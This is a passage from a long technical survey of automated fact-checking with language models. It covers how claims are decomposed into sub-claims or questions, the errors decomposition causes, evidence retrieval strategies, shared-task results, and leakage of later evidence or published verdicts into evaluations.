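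Song's team compared their method, VeriScore, with SAFE, a pipeline by Jerry Wei and colleagues that reuses the FActScore prompt. Three raters preferred VeriScore's lists of claims in 334 of 360 judgements. However, the raters were told to choose the list with the most checkable and least uncheckable content, which is what the team had designed VeriScore to produce.

ClaimDecomp splits claims into yes/no questions instead of statements. Chen and colleagues call a question literal if it follows from the wording of the claim, and implied if a person needs extra knowledge to think of it. A claim has about two literal questions and one implied question on average. Chen and colleagues also showed raters 42 claims with questions from either ClaimDecomp or QABriefs, an earlier dataset with broader questions such as "What are Payday lenders?" On a scale from 1 to 5 for how much the questions would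 help someone judge the claim, ClaimDecomp scored 3.60 and QABriefs 2.88.

FOLK, the method that resisted planted labels in Serafeimidi's test, uses logical notation. Wang and Shu (2023), in *Explainable Claim Verification via Knowledge-Grounded Reasoning with Large Language Models*, have a model translate the claim into predicates, each of which names a relation and the things it connects. One HoVer claim is that Lubabalo Kondlo won silver at the 2012 SportAccord World Mind Games and that the event was inaugurated in Beijing in July 2011. GPT-3.5 turned this into two predicates, Won(Lubabalo Kondlo, a silver medal) and one of the form Inaugurated(event, date, place), filled in with the Games, July 2011 and Beijing.

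The model then wrote a question for each predicate. The answers confirmed that Kondlo won the medal but dated the inauguration to December 2011, so the second predicate is false and the claim is not supported. The notation makes the model specify who did what, but it can still lose information. The first predicate omits the event at which Kondlo won the medal, and the model restored it only when it wrote the question.

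ProgramFC turns the claim into a program that a computer can run. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-Checking Complex Claims with Program-Guided Reasoning*, used 20 worked examples to prompt Codex, a language model trained on computer code, to write these programs. The programs can call three functions: Question answers a question, Verify judges a simple statement, and Predict combines the results. One of their examples is the claim that James Cameron and the director of the film *Interstellar* were both born in Canada. The program checks whether Cameron was born in Canada, then finds out who directed *Interstellar*. It inserts the answer, Christopher Nolan, into the next statement, "Christopher Nolan was born in Canada". A plain list of sub-claims can't pass an answer from one part to another.

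### The 1956 platform in three forms

The claim about the 1956 Republican platform splits similarly in all three notations. In the ClaimDecomp style, the four sub-claims each become a literal yes/no question. An annotator who had read Issa and Jacobson's article might add an implied question, such as "Does the list give a fair picture of the platform as a whole?"

In the FOLK style, the claim becomes four predicates joined by "and":

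Supported(1956 Republican Party platform, equal pay) ∧ Supported(1956 Republican Party platform, the minimum wage) ∧ Supported(1956 Republican Party platform, asylum for refugees) ∧ Supported(1956 Republican Party platform, protections for unions)

In the ProgramFC style, it becomes:

```
fact_1 = Verify("The 1956 Republican Party platform supported equal pay.")
fact_2 = Verify("The 1956 Republican Party platform supported the minimum wage.")
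fact_3 = Verify("The 1956 Republican Party platform supported asylum for refugees.")
fact_4 = Verify("The 1956 Republican Party platform supported protections for unions.")
label = Predict(fact_1 and fact_2 and fact_3 and fact_4)
```

The program doesn't need the Question function because no part depends on another. It would need it if the claim were about "the platform on which Dwight Eisenhower won re-election":

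```
answer_1 = Question("In which year did Dwight Eisenhower win re-election?")
fact_1 = Verify("The {answer_1} Republican Party platform supported equal pay.")
```

Only the ClaimDecomp version includes questions about what the claim leaves out. FOLK and ProgramFC translate the wording of a claim, and both papers list this as a limitation, because the claims they tested can mostly be split by following their grammar. The ProgramFC paper gives the counterexample "Aristotle couldn't have used a laptop". To check it, a program must establish when Aristotle lived and when the laptop was invented, neither of which the sentence mentions. In preliminary tests on such claims, Codex had difficulty writing a correct program.

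### All at once, or one question after another

FActScore, VeriScore, ClaimDecomp and FOLK write the whole list of parts before looking at any evidence, so the evidence can't change the list. ProgramFC can insert earlier answers into later steps, but the steps are fixed in advance.

A fixed plan becomes riskier as claims get longer. Pan's team examined 300 HoVer claims that ProgramFC had judged wrongly, 100 for each number of hops.

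| Cause of the wrong verdict | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program, but a step returned a wrong answer | 71% | 62% | 23% |
| Faulty program | 29% | 38% | 77% |
| of which: wrong structure | 19% | 13% | 57% |

In one four-hop claim, a ghost town called Emery is near a city that lies close to the Ohio Turnpike. The program looked up which city is near Emery, then checked whether that city, rather than Emery itself, was near the one by the turnpike. The percentages are shares of the failures, so they don't measure how often Codex writes a faulty program overall.

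In *Towards LLM-based Fact Verification on News Claims*, Zhang and Gao (2023) let the questions depend on earlier answers. Their method, HiSS, first splits the claim into its explicit sub-claims. For each sub-claim, the model writes a probing question, obtains the answer, and writes the next question with that answer in its input. If the model reports that it isn't confident about an answer, the system searches Google.

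They illustrate the need for this with the claim that Donald Trump has said he loves war, "including with nukes". A model with an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt answered "true" and cited speeches for which it had no evidence, but fact-checkers had rated the claim half-true. Trump had said that he loved war "in a certain way", and had said of nuclear weapons that Japan might be better off with them. A sub-claim such as "Donald Trump has expressed a love for war" is true but incomplete. The useful information comes from follow-up questions about his exact words and the context, and a system must find a remark before it can ask sensible questions about its context.

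*BiDeV* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) asks its questions before splitting the claim. One prompt looks for people or facts that the claim leaves unidentified and writes a question about them, another answers it from the evidence, and a third rewrites the claim with the answer. A decomposer then splits the rewritten claim. For example, one claim describes the writer of the novel *Horizon* as an American woman who was younger than the author of *Dubin's Lives*. The rewritten version names Lois McMaster Bujold and Bernard Malamud and gives Malamud's birth year, 1914. When Liu's team removed the components one at a time, removing the question-writing step hurt performance most. However, if the system identifies the wrong novelist, the mistake becomes part of the claim and every later step checks the wrong person.

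### What makes a good split

Chen's team want a set of questions to be comprehensive and concise, and each question to be relevant and clear. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) scores each sub-claim for verifiability, faithfulness and clarity, and the whole set for coverage and uniqueness. Combined with the FActScore definition, these lists give four main requirements that are hard to meet all at once: the parts should cover the whole claim, each part should make sense alone and contain one fact, and no part should repeat another.

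Small parts often don't make sense alone. FActScore extracted the statement "His notable film credits include The Game" from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, but the statement doesn't give a search engine the actor's name. Facts can also depend on each other, even when they include every name. FActScore's annotators marked some facts irrelevant because they depended on an earlier, unsupported fact. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) cites work by Wanner and colleagues that treats this as a conflict between isolating facts and restoring their context.

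Putting the context back makes the parts longer and more repetitive. All four sub-claims about the 1956 platform repeat the party and the year, so a wrong year would make all four false. Chen's team avoids the repetition by not requiring its questions to stand alone. That works for a verifier that also receives the original claim, but not for a search engine that receives only the question.

Full coverage can also lead to repetition. SAFE split one statement into four: that Longwood House is a place, that it is a museum about Napoleon, that it is among the best of these museums, and that it is among the best of them in the world. The last implies the other three. If the score is the share of facts that are true, a statement that exaggerates the museum's quality still scores two out of four.

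The best size for a part also depends on the verifier. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, define the atomicity of a statement as log₂ of the number of facts it contains, so one fact has atomicity 0 and four facts have 2. They merged the human-checked FActScore facts in pairs to make larger statements. They also split single facts further, to a level they call −1. For example, they split "The String is a collection of poetry" into "String exists", "String is a collection" and "The collection is composed of poetry", some of which are trivial.

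Lu's team found that different verifiers were most confident with different numbers of facts per statement. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model with retrieved evidence was most confident with two facts rather than one. Confidence is only a proxy for accuracy, but the two were strongly correlated in the team's tests (r = 0.88). The team therefore trained a decomposer to fit the number of facts per statement to the verifier.

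Splitting too little also causes errors. The error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* includes claims with several parts that the decomposer left whole and the verifier accepted on evidence for only some of those parts. V and colleagues found both problems when they ran ProgramFC on QuanTemp, where it split one claim too finely, left another whole and got both wrong. Language models seem to split too finely more often than too little. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT and human annotators got the same number of claims from 211 of 277 sentences, and ChatGPT produced more claims than the humans for 48 of the other 66.

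### Four ways a split goes wrong

In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) looked at cases in which a verifier judged a text correctly as a whole but wrongly after it was split, and sorted the faults into four types.

| Error | Original text | What the decomposer wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted context or logical relation | Because Imran Khan criticised Macron's comments on Islam, France cancelled the visas of 183 Pakistanis and deported 118. | France cancelled 183 visas. France deported 118 people. |
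| Ambiguity | Robert Koch discovered the bacterium that causes tuberculosis in 1882. | "The bacterium was discovered in 1882." |
| Over-splitting | A chatbot's cautious answer about the Sukhoi Su-57, a Russian fighter jet | "I am an AI language model.", "I cannot make subjective statements." and many more |
| Altered meaning | Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal founded the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. | Four statements that Marcos or Rizal did not found one of the two institutions |

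The last error is the most damaging. The claim about Marcos, a former president of the Philippines, and Rizal, a Filipino national hero, is false. The decomposer put "not" into every part, which made all four parts true. A perfect verifier would accept each one, and the "and" rule would label the false claim true.

Omission can have the same effect. In another example, the claim that other countries have proved the US Food and Drug Administration wrong to withdraw approval of hydroxychloroquine as a COVID drug produces the sub-claim "Other countries have proved something". This leaves out the accusation and is true of any claim about other countries.

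Zheng and Lee give an example of a smaller change in meaning. GPT-4o, using the FActScore prompt, split the claim "Cristiano Ronaldo and his team lost in all their international matches" into "Cristiano Ronaldo has a team" and "Cristiano Ronaldo and his team lost all their international matches". The original claim presupposes that Ronaldo has a team, and the split turns this into a separate assertion.

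Zheng and Lee argue that a bad split can produce a wrong verdict even if the verifier judges every part correctly. That is true of the Marcos claim, but not of this one under the "and" rule, because the second part is false and so the verdict is still "false". If the score is the share of true parts, however, the extra part gives a completely false claim a score of 50%. A strict verifier could also reject a true claim because the match report never states that the player has a team.

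Over-splitting is harder to define than the other errors. Hu and colleagues object that the Su-57 split lists delays and budget constraints as separate challenges. Under FActScore's definition these are two facts, so separating them is correct. Hu and colleagues used GPT-4o to count errors across whole datasets. It agreed with human evaluators on 83% of a sample of 100 splits, so the counts are approximate.

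By those counts, FActScore over-splits far more than VeriScore, while VeriScore omits context more often. Both tendencies follow from the instructions. Under FActScore, the model has to find independent facts, so it keeps splitting even when a sentence is already short. This explains why ambiguity and altered meaning were more common when FActScore split single claims than when it split long answers. VeriScore leaves out anything that doesn't look checkable, which sometimes includes something important.

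The Su-57 answer illustrates the difference between the two methods. It ends with a prediction that the aircraft's success "will depend on a variety of factors", including how it performs in combat. FActScore turned this into parts such as "One factor is its performance in combat situations", which leaves out what it is a factor in. VeriScore dropped the sentence. Hu and colleagues count the omission as a loss of key information, but a vague prediction is close to what Song's team wanted VeriScore to skip, so some of its omissions are arguably intended.

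### Having a model repair the split

Hu and colleagues also tested whether a model can fix these errors. The prompt defined the four error types and gave worked examples. The model reviewed a split, named any errors and wrote a better version. GPT-4o-mini then judged the parts, using evidence from Google. The scores below are balanced accuracy. BingChat is a set of long answers from Microsoft's Bing Chat.

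| Dataset | FActScore split | After repair | VeriScore split | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaimDecomp | 58.1 | 58.6 | 59.4 | 59.9 |
| FELM | 57.9 | 67.0 | 67.3 | 68.3 |
| BingChat | 49.9 | 56.7 | 54.2 | 55.2 |

Repair helped in all six cases, but the gains were large only for FActScore splits of long answers, which had started well behind the VeriScore splits of the same answers. The FELM test uses only 184 answers, so VeriScore's one-point gain there is about two answers. The same verifier scored 65.3 on FELM without splitting, so most of FActScore's nine-point gain recovered points that had been lost by splitting.

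Part of the gain may come from splitting less. The repair prompt lets the model answer "No need for decomposition" and return the original text. One of its worked examples starts with three statements, that North America, Europe and Asia each surround the Arctic Ocean, and merges them into one. The scores combine splits that the model improved with splits that it undid.

Repairing the claim about French visas also has a drawback. In the prompt's corrected version, both sub-claims begin with "Due to Imran Khan's criticism of Macron's comments on Islam". This restores the cause, but each sub-claim now contains two things to check, what France did and why. If France cancelled the visas for another reason, both sub-claims are false even though it did cancel them.

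### Comparisons, causes and misleading wholes

Splitting some claims loses part of their meaning even when the decomposer makes none of these errors. For example, if a decomposer splits "Bujold was younger than Malamud" into two birth dates, the comparison is lost. BiDeV keeps the comparison by inserting Malamud's birth year, which it has already found, to get the sub-claim that Bujold was born after 1914.

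Splitting a claim into parts works when the parts are comparable. ClaimDecomp includes a claim by Joe Biden with two correct statistics. They cover different time periods, so they are not directly comparable, and PolitiFact rated the claim half-true. A decomposer that turned each statistic into a sub-claim would find both sub-claims true and miss this problem.

Causal claims are harder to split, because the link between two events also needs checking, and evidence for the link is often scarcer than evidence for the events. Song and colleagues use the claim that the impeachment of the US president Andrew Johnson set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct. The part "Congress impeached Johnson" is easy to confirm but has little to do with the claim. VeriScore therefore leaves such claims whole.

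The problem then arises during verification. When annotators checked 320 VeriScore claims against search results, they found 55% supported and only 2.8% contradicted. For another 40%, the results neither supported nor contradicted at least one part of the claim. One reason was that the results didn't confirm the connection between the parts.

Claims that mislead although every part is true are the hardest to split. *The Warrant Gap* proposes judging the evidence for each part against the full claim to restore lost context, but notes that this doesn't solve half-truths, where the missing context is in neither the claim nor the evidence for its parts. Implied questions try to bring that context in. Chen's team sorted the implied questions its annotators wrote into four groups.

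| What the question requires | Share | Claim | Implied question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge | 38.8% | The stock market crashed when Obama was elected. | Did Obama cause the crash? |
| Context | 37.6% | With voting by mail, thousands of people sign ballots "all over the place". | Do mail-in ballots carry a greater risk of fraud? |
| Implicit meaning | 16.5% | Nancy Pelosi bought Tesla shares the day before an order on electric vehicles. | Was this improper insider trading? |
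| Statistical rigour | 7.1% | No other country has as many gun deaths as the US. | Does the US have the highest percentage of gun deaths? |

The annotators could read the fact-checker's explanation when they wrote these questions, which an automatic system would not have. Chen's team trained T5-3B, a model with three billion parameters, to write questions from the claim and its speaker, date and venue. On 50 claims, it produced 74% of the annotators' literal questions but only 18% of the implied ones. When the team also gave the model the fact-checker's explanation, it produced 95% of the literal questions and 50% of the implied ones.

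A larger and newer model would probably do better, especially on questions that need domain knowledge. Questions about context often depend on facts that the system has yet to find, and it needs good questions to find them. Chen and colleagues suggest alternating between writing questions and searching for evidence, starting with a search on the claim itself. HiSS works similarly within each sub-claim.

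For the 1956 platform, the approach would have to start with a search that returns more of the document than the four policies the claim mentions. Without that, a decomposer could only guess that the platform also contained conservative positions. Guessing can also produce sub-questions about side issues, which Chungkham and colleagues blamed for the lower scores in their own test.

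## Finding the evidence

With either approach, a system's verdict depends on its evidence. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) tested language models and complete fact-checking systems on four datasets. Replacing the retrieved evidence with gold evidence raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points, depending on the model.

Systems get their evidence in four main ways. A model can answer from memory or reason over the results of a search for the whole claim. A system can run a separate search for each sub-claim, or keep searching until the model judges the evidence sufficient. The table gives queries each design might send for the claim about the 1956 Republican platform.

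| Design | Queries | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought from memory | None | The platform's exact wording, and any policy the model never learned about or remembers wrongly |
| Chain of thought after one search | "The 1956 Republican Party platform supported equal pay, the minimum wage ..." | A page that covers only one of the policies |
| One search per sub-claim | "1956 Republican Party platform equal pay" and three more like it | The conservative parts of the platform, because no sub-claim mentions them |
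| Repeated search | "1956 Republican Party platform equal pay", then perhaps "1956 Republican Party platform refugees" and "1956 Republican Party platform full text" | Anything it would have found after the point where it stopped |

Models judge claims poorly from memory alone. *ClaimCheck* reports that, without evidence, GPT-4o scored 53.2% on AVeriTeC, GPT-4o-mini 46.8% and Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, 26.0%. Random guessing among the four verdicts would score 25%. Memory is more useful for the 1956 claim, because the platform and articles about it were online for years before these models were trained, but it cannot help with a claim about last week's speech.

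### Why "there were delays" retrieves badly

Splitting a claim produces short statements, some of which make poor search queries. For example, a decomposer could reduce the chatbot's answer about the Su-57 fighter jet to parts such as "There were delays". This query fails because of how a search ranks documents.

The standard keyword method, BM25, gives a document points for every query word it contains, with more points for rarer words. A simple version of the weight is ln(N/n), where N is the number of documents in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. In a collection of 1,000 articles, a word that occurs in five of them has a weight of 5.3, and a word that occurs in 500 has a weight of 0.7. "There" and "were" occur in almost every article, so their weights are close to zero. "Delays" might occur in 200 articles, for a weight of 1.6, but most of those would be about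 trains, building projects or court cases. The query doesn't include "Su-57", the word that would have identified the right articles.

Embedding search has a similar problem. A model turns each text into a long list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings, and the search returns the passages whose lists are closest to the query's. The query "There were delays" is close to any passage about something being late.

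The remedy is to put the context back before searching. In *ClaimCheck*, a language model first rewrites the claim to include its date, its speaker and the web address where it appeared. The model then uses the rewritten claim to write a short search query for each question about the claim. The system doesn't use the questions themselves as queries because the team found that they were often too long to work well.

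### What a search for the whole claim misses

A whole-claim query has plenty of context, but it favours documents that resemble the whole claim. Suppose the Occupy Democrats meme had listed one more policy, which the 1956 platform rejected. Web pages that repeat the meme would match every phrase of the query. A 1956 newspaper report about the rejection would match only one, so it would rank far below them. If the system keeps only three snippets, as Chungkham's team did, all three could be copies of the meme, and the model would receive three sources that support the claim.

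The problem grows with the number of topics in a claim. *ClaimCheck* gives the example of a 66-word passage from a speech, which accuses Donald Trump of calling climate change a hoax, proposing to use a nuclear bomb against hurricanes and complaining about a lack of airports in the Revolutionary War. No single web page is likely to cover all three well. The system writes a question for each accusation, searches for it and reads the top five pages one at a time. For each page, the model either answers the question, saves the page as relevant but not an answer, or discards it. If no page helps, the system records the question as unanswerable and passes that on to the verdict stage.

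A small test supports the idea that questions help. The organisers of AVeriTeC, a competition for research teams' fact-checking systems, searched for evidence on 20 claims in several ways and counted how often the search returned everything a checker would need. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) gives these results.

| Search queries | Claims with complete evidence, out of 20 |
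|---|---|
| The claim alone | 6 |
| Questions from a language model | 9 |
| Questions from human annotators | 16 |
| The full list of queries behind the competition's document store | 19 |

With 20 claims, the difference between six and nine could easily be luck. The difference between nine and 16 is more convincing and suggests that the quality of the questions matters more than whether a system uses questions at all. The 19 is not a realistic target, because the organisers generated that list partly from the annotators' answers, which a real checker would not have.

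### A winner that searched with the whole claim

The results of the 2025 competition seem to contradict this test. Seven teams took part, using open models on a single graphics card and at most one minute per claim. CTU AIC, the team from the Czech Technical University, won with a score of 33.2. It searched with the claim itself, and its model, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, then wrote questions, answers and a verdict in one go from the documents, which is close to chain-of-thought verification. The runner-up, HUMANE, scored 27.1. It had a model write an imaginary fact-checking article about the claim and searched for documents that resembled it. Most teams that began with questions instead finished below these two.

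The score counts a verdict as correct only if the evidence also covers more than half of the facts in the annotators' evidence, so a score of 33.2 is much harder to reach than an accuracy of 33.2%.

Akhtar and colleagues explain why the result is weaker evidence about splitting than it seems. The teams searched AVeriTeC's ready-made store of web pages instead of the open web. The organisers had filled that store using the annotators' questions and answers as well as the claim, so someone had already split the claim and run the separate searches before the competition began. A whole-claim query is good enough to pick documents from such a store, but the test with 20 claims suggests that it often fails on the open web. CTU AIC also ran the largest model and context that fitted the hardware, without the compression most other teams used, which may explain part of its lead.

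When the organisers put GPT-4o, a bigger commercial model, into the winning system, its score fell to 26.9, and with GPT-4o mini it was 31.8. They hadn't adapted the system to either model, so this is weak evidence about the models. No system scored above 0.1 on claims whose correct verdict was "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence". CTU AIC scored 0.40 on claims about events and 0.17 on numerical ones.

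The 2026 competition used claims that combine text with an image, such as a photograph with a false caption. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that HUMANE won with a score of 54.6, against 11.4 for the organisers' baseline. This score can't be compared with the 2025 one because the evidence had to cover only 30% of the annotators' facts.

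The leading systems in 2026 used quite different designs. HUMANE asked questions in sequence, using earlier answers as input. ADA-AGGR, which almost tied with it at 53.7, did not use this sequential design. REVEAL did, and came fifth with 23.6, though it used a much smaller model than HUMANE's Gemini 2.5 Pro. No team compared the two designs with everything else held equal, and Cao and colleagues list as an open question whether a system needs generated questions or repeated questioning at all. Removing the question-answering step from ADA-AGGR saved a good deal of time with little loss in performance.

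HUMANE's other advantage came from collecting pages again with a better tool. Many pages in the store were empty because of login walls, or contained only menus and cookie notices. Collecting them again gave HUMANE 24.4% more text for checking the written part of the claims. In the 2025 store, an average of only 593 of the 1,019 addresses per claim had usable text, so a search can find the right page and still give the model no text to use.

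### Searching until there is enough

Repeated searching could fix the weaknesses of the other designs, since a system can detect missing evidence and search for it. However, it is difficult to decide when the system should stop searching.

Rolinger and Liu's *Graph-of-Thoughts for Fact-Checking with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system, built for the 2025 competition, that uses its predicted verdict to decide when to stop searching. The system writes several questions about the claim, removes near-duplicates and starts a separate line of enquiry from each remaining question. For every question, it retrieves several documents, answers from each one, merges the answers and predicts a verdict. If the verdict is "not enough evidence", it writes another question that takes the earlier answers into account, up to a fixed number of rounds. Any other verdict ends the line of enquiry.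 Finally, the system chooses the overall verdict by a vote across the lines.

To teach the model to recognise incomplete evidence, Rolinger and Liu took training claims with several questions and answers, removed the last ones and labelled the remainder "not enough evidence". This didn't work well. On the 500 development claims, F1 was 82.4 for refuted claims, 61.5 for supported ones, 5.0 for conflicting ones and 0 for "not enough evidence". The system gave that last verdict only ten times and was wrong each time. Rolinger and Liu conclude that the system tends to stop too early and that they found no reliable test of whether the evidence is sufficient.

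Part of the problem comes from AVeriTeC, where the annotators' first question often just rephrases the claim. A model trained on such questions learns to generate shallow ones. For the claim about the 1956 platform, the first question might be whether the platform supported equal pay and a minimum wage. The answer is yes, so the model predicts "supported" and the system stops before checking what else the platform contained.

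Other systems leave the decision to the model's general judgement. One is Papelo, which searches once and then sends further queries to fill gaps. In *ClaimCheck*'s comparison on AVeriTeC with live web search, Papelo reached 41.5%, against 62.6% for ClaimCheck's single round of questions. A later version of *ClaimCheck*, which can search again after summarising its first results, reached 76.4%. It also uses new prompts and an even smaller model, Qwen3-4B, so the improvement can't be credited to repeated searching alone.

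### When evidence makes the verdict worse

Bad evidence can be worse than none. ClimateCheck, one of the datasets that Usmanova and colleagues used, pairs social media posts about the climate with a collection of 394,269 scientific abstracts. On this dataset, Llama models were less accurate with search results than without them, and two of the leading systems from the 2025 AVeriTeC competition did worse than a simple statistical classifier that saw only the words of the claim. The classifier's success means that the wording of these claims contains clues to the verdict, as it did in HoVer, so the dataset understates the value of evidence.

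*ClaimCheck* reports a similar result but doesn't discuss it. GPT-4o judged 53.2% of claims correctly from memory, but only 39.6% of the same claims when it used the evidence ClaimCheck had collected. The prompts differed, and a model with thin evidence may answer "not enough evidence" more often, which is usually marked wrong on this dataset even when it is reasonable. ClaimCheck's own fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model scored 62.6% with the same evidence, so how useful the evidence was depended on the model.

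A query can also be biased. Bakke and Heggelund had a model write imaginary fact-checking articles that supported a claim, opposed it or were neutral, then searched for documents resembling each article. The documents found with supporting and opposing articles had an overlap of only 0.42, where 1 would mean identical results. The final scores hardly changed, which suggests that the verdict on most claims didn't depend on exactly which documents the search returned. The slant of the query would probably matter more for a disputed claim with good sources on both sides.

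Sources can also conflict because one of them is about something else, like the quotation from the 1928 platform that misled the chains of thought in the test by Chungkham's team. Including the year in a sub-claim makes the search more likely to find the right platform, but a page about 1928 can still rank highly if it matches every word except "1956".

### Evidence from the future

Fact-checkers are usually tested years after the claims were made, so both the search and the model may have information that nobody had at the time. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (Lu and Setiawan, 2026) gives the example of the claim that COVID-19 was manufactured in a laboratory. Facebook removed posts making this claim as false in April 2020 and allowed them again in May 2021, when the idea had begun to receive serious attention. A model that checks the claim today has been trained on text about the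 later debate.

The organisers of AVeriTeC tried to use only pages that existed before the claim. Lu and Setiawan looked up publication dates for the evidence and found a reliable date for 2,232 answers, of which 419 (18.8%) came from pages published after the claim. On claims whose verdict is either true or false, accuracy was 84.4% with all the evidence and 78.2% with only the evidence they could date to before the claim. About half of the gap, 3.1 points, comes from evidence published after the claim. The rest arose because their filter also discarded undated pages, many of which may have been old enough. On an extended version of QuanTemp, where only 4.1% of the evidence was published after the claim, the effect was negligible.

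Restricting a live search by date does not reliably keep out later information. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) found that pages revealing later outcomes got through the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo. *ClaimCheck* excludes pages posted after the claim, yet the diagram of its method includes a US Environmental Protection Agency press release about Lee Zeldin, who became the agency's administrator in 2025, whereas AVeriTeC's original claims end in 2021.

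Information in the model's memory is harder to remove. To detect it, Lu and Setiawan asked Qwen3-14B to judge AVeriTeC claims without evidence, then replaced the names in each claim with placeholders and asked again. Overall accuracy fell only from 71.0% to 67.8%, but the share of true claims the model labelled correctly fell from 42.1% to 13.1%. For the claim that Russia had developed a new vaccine against COVID-19, the model's confidence that the claim was true fell from 100% to 0%.

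They interpret the drop as a sign that the model had been recalling how events turned out. The test is cruder than this suggests, because the placeholders remove more than cues to memory. The automatic tool turned the vaccine claim into a statement that some country had developed a vaccine to fight "PERSON_1", which nobody could verify. Their interpretation does get support from a control model whose training ended before the events, since its result moved in the opposite direction. In any case, a model without evidence can't judge a claim from its wording alone, and this one had only its memory to use.

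In the 2026 AVerImaTeC results, by contrast, most teams scored higher on claims published after January 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro's training data ends, than on earlier ones. Cao and colleagues think this is because evidence on recent events is easier to find. But only 22 of the 352 claims were that recent, and several teams used other models with different cut-off dates, so the higher scores offer little reassurance.

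### When the search finds the published fact-check

The most direct leak occurs when a search returns an existing fact-check of the claim being tested. A live search for the 1956 platform claim is likely to return the PolitiFact article by Issa and Jacobson, and the system can then copy its rating. This is fine in everyday use. *ClaimCheck* looks first for existing fact-checks from trusted organisations, which raised its accuracy from 59.8% to 62.6%. But in a test, copying makes the system look better at checking claims than it is, and it will have no rating to copy when a claim is new.

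The largest recent study of language models as political fact-checkers, *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025), tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on a sample of 6,137 claims from PolitiFact's first 18 years, up to October 2024. Each model had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings or answer that there was not enough information.

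Some models answered from memory, and some could search the web. In a further condition, every model also received summaries of PolitiFact articles from a database of about 24,000, chosen by their similarity to the claim. The scores below are macro-F1 on the six ratings, and models that received summaries got six per claim. The search versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini are separate models from OpenAI.

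| Model | Memory | Web search | Summaries | Search and summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26 | 76 | 90 | 92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 23 | 57 | 89 | 81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32 | 27 | 88 | 87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 29 | 25 | 88 | 88 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 38 | – | 91 | – |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 27 | – | 90 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 25 | – | 89 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 31 | – | 89 | – |
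| Llama 3.2 90B | 20 | – | 84 | – |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14 | – | 38 | – |

When the models answered from memory, none scored above 38. Reasoning helped a little. OpenAI's o1 scored 12 points more than GPT-4o, and DeepSeek-R1 scored six points more than DeepSeek-V3, but Gemini's reasoning version scored three points less than the ordinary one. This is to be expected, because a longer chain of thought can't supply a fact the model doesn't have.

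With web search, GPT-4o gained 50 points and GPT-4o mini 34, while the two Gemini models lost a few. DeVerna's team call the gains moderate, but that averages two very different outcomes. Gemini 2.0 Flash cited a web address in only 14 of its answers, and the reasoning version in none, so search may hardly have worked for them. The GPT models cited addresses in more than 60% of their answers, and about 45% of their answers linked to the exact PolitiFact article about the claim, so much of their gain probably came from finding the published verdict.

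The summaries raised macro-F1 by 233% on average over 35 comparisons. This is a relative gain (the increase divided by the starting score), and it is large mainly because the starting scores are low. Llama 3.2 11B had the largest relative gain, 351%, rising from 15 to 66. GPT-4o with search had the best final score, 92, but its relative gain was only 21% because it started at 76. The absolute scores are more useful than these percentages. Most models rose from between 20 and 38 to between 80 and 91.

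Those scores overstate how well the models can check facts, because each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict in brackets. The six summaries included the one for the right claim in 98% of cases, so the model nearly always had the correct rating in its input and only had to find the matching summary and repeat its rating. Llama 3.2 3B mostly failed even at this. GPT-4o with search succeeded on almost everything except "Pants on Fire" claims, 64% of which it rated correctly.

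DeVerna and colleagues conclude that language models are limited mainly by access to the right information rather than by how they reason over it. Their experiment can't establish that, because they never supplied the summaries without the verdicts. In Serafeimidi's test, which supplied the fact-checkers' articles without the verdict, GPT-4o-mini was right on only about 63% of claims, although it chose from three verdicts instead of six. The measures differ, but the comparison suggests that much of the success of DeVerna's models came from seeing the verdict.

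The study shows that a good database of fact-checks is valuable when a claim has been checked before, which is common because false claims circulate for years. But when the database didn't return the right summary, models often gave a rating anyway instead of indicating that they had too little information.

### Claims less than a day old

New claims make a better test, because usually nobody has published a verdict on them yet. *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims* (Arya, Yenne and Kumar, 2026) describes RealTiCheck, a system built for such claims. It uses language models to write web searches and to judge whether each news article supports the claim, then combines these judgements into one verdict, "supported" or "not supported".

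On existing benchmarks, RealTiCheck had a macro-F1 of 81. Using only mainstream news improved macro-F1 by 5.9%, using only documents that passed a relevance check improved it by 14.7%, and using both filters improved it by 19.1%. A majority vote among the articles often did worse than a fixed threshold for the share of articles that must support the claim, plausibly because many articles on a topic neither confirm nor deny the specific claim, so even a true claim may not win a majority.

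The team then hired seven professional fact-checkers for six days to judge 174 claims that were less than 24 hours old. The verdict "supported" was right 88% of the time when 75% of the evidence had to support a claim. A 25% threshold gave the best balance between wrongly accepting claims and missing true ones, with an F1 of 83 for supported claims. On claims where all the fact-checkers agreed, that F1 reached 87. An editor could choose a strict threshold on an ordinary day and a looser one during an election, when missing a claim may do more harm.

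These figures are encouraging, but they aren't directly comparable to the benchmark score of 81, because they cover only supported claims and the benchmark score averages over both verdicts. The claims and evidence were at least as new to the software as to the fact-checkers, which rules out most of the leaks described above. However, an old rumour that resurfaces may already have a fact-check online.

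### Chatbots that people use now

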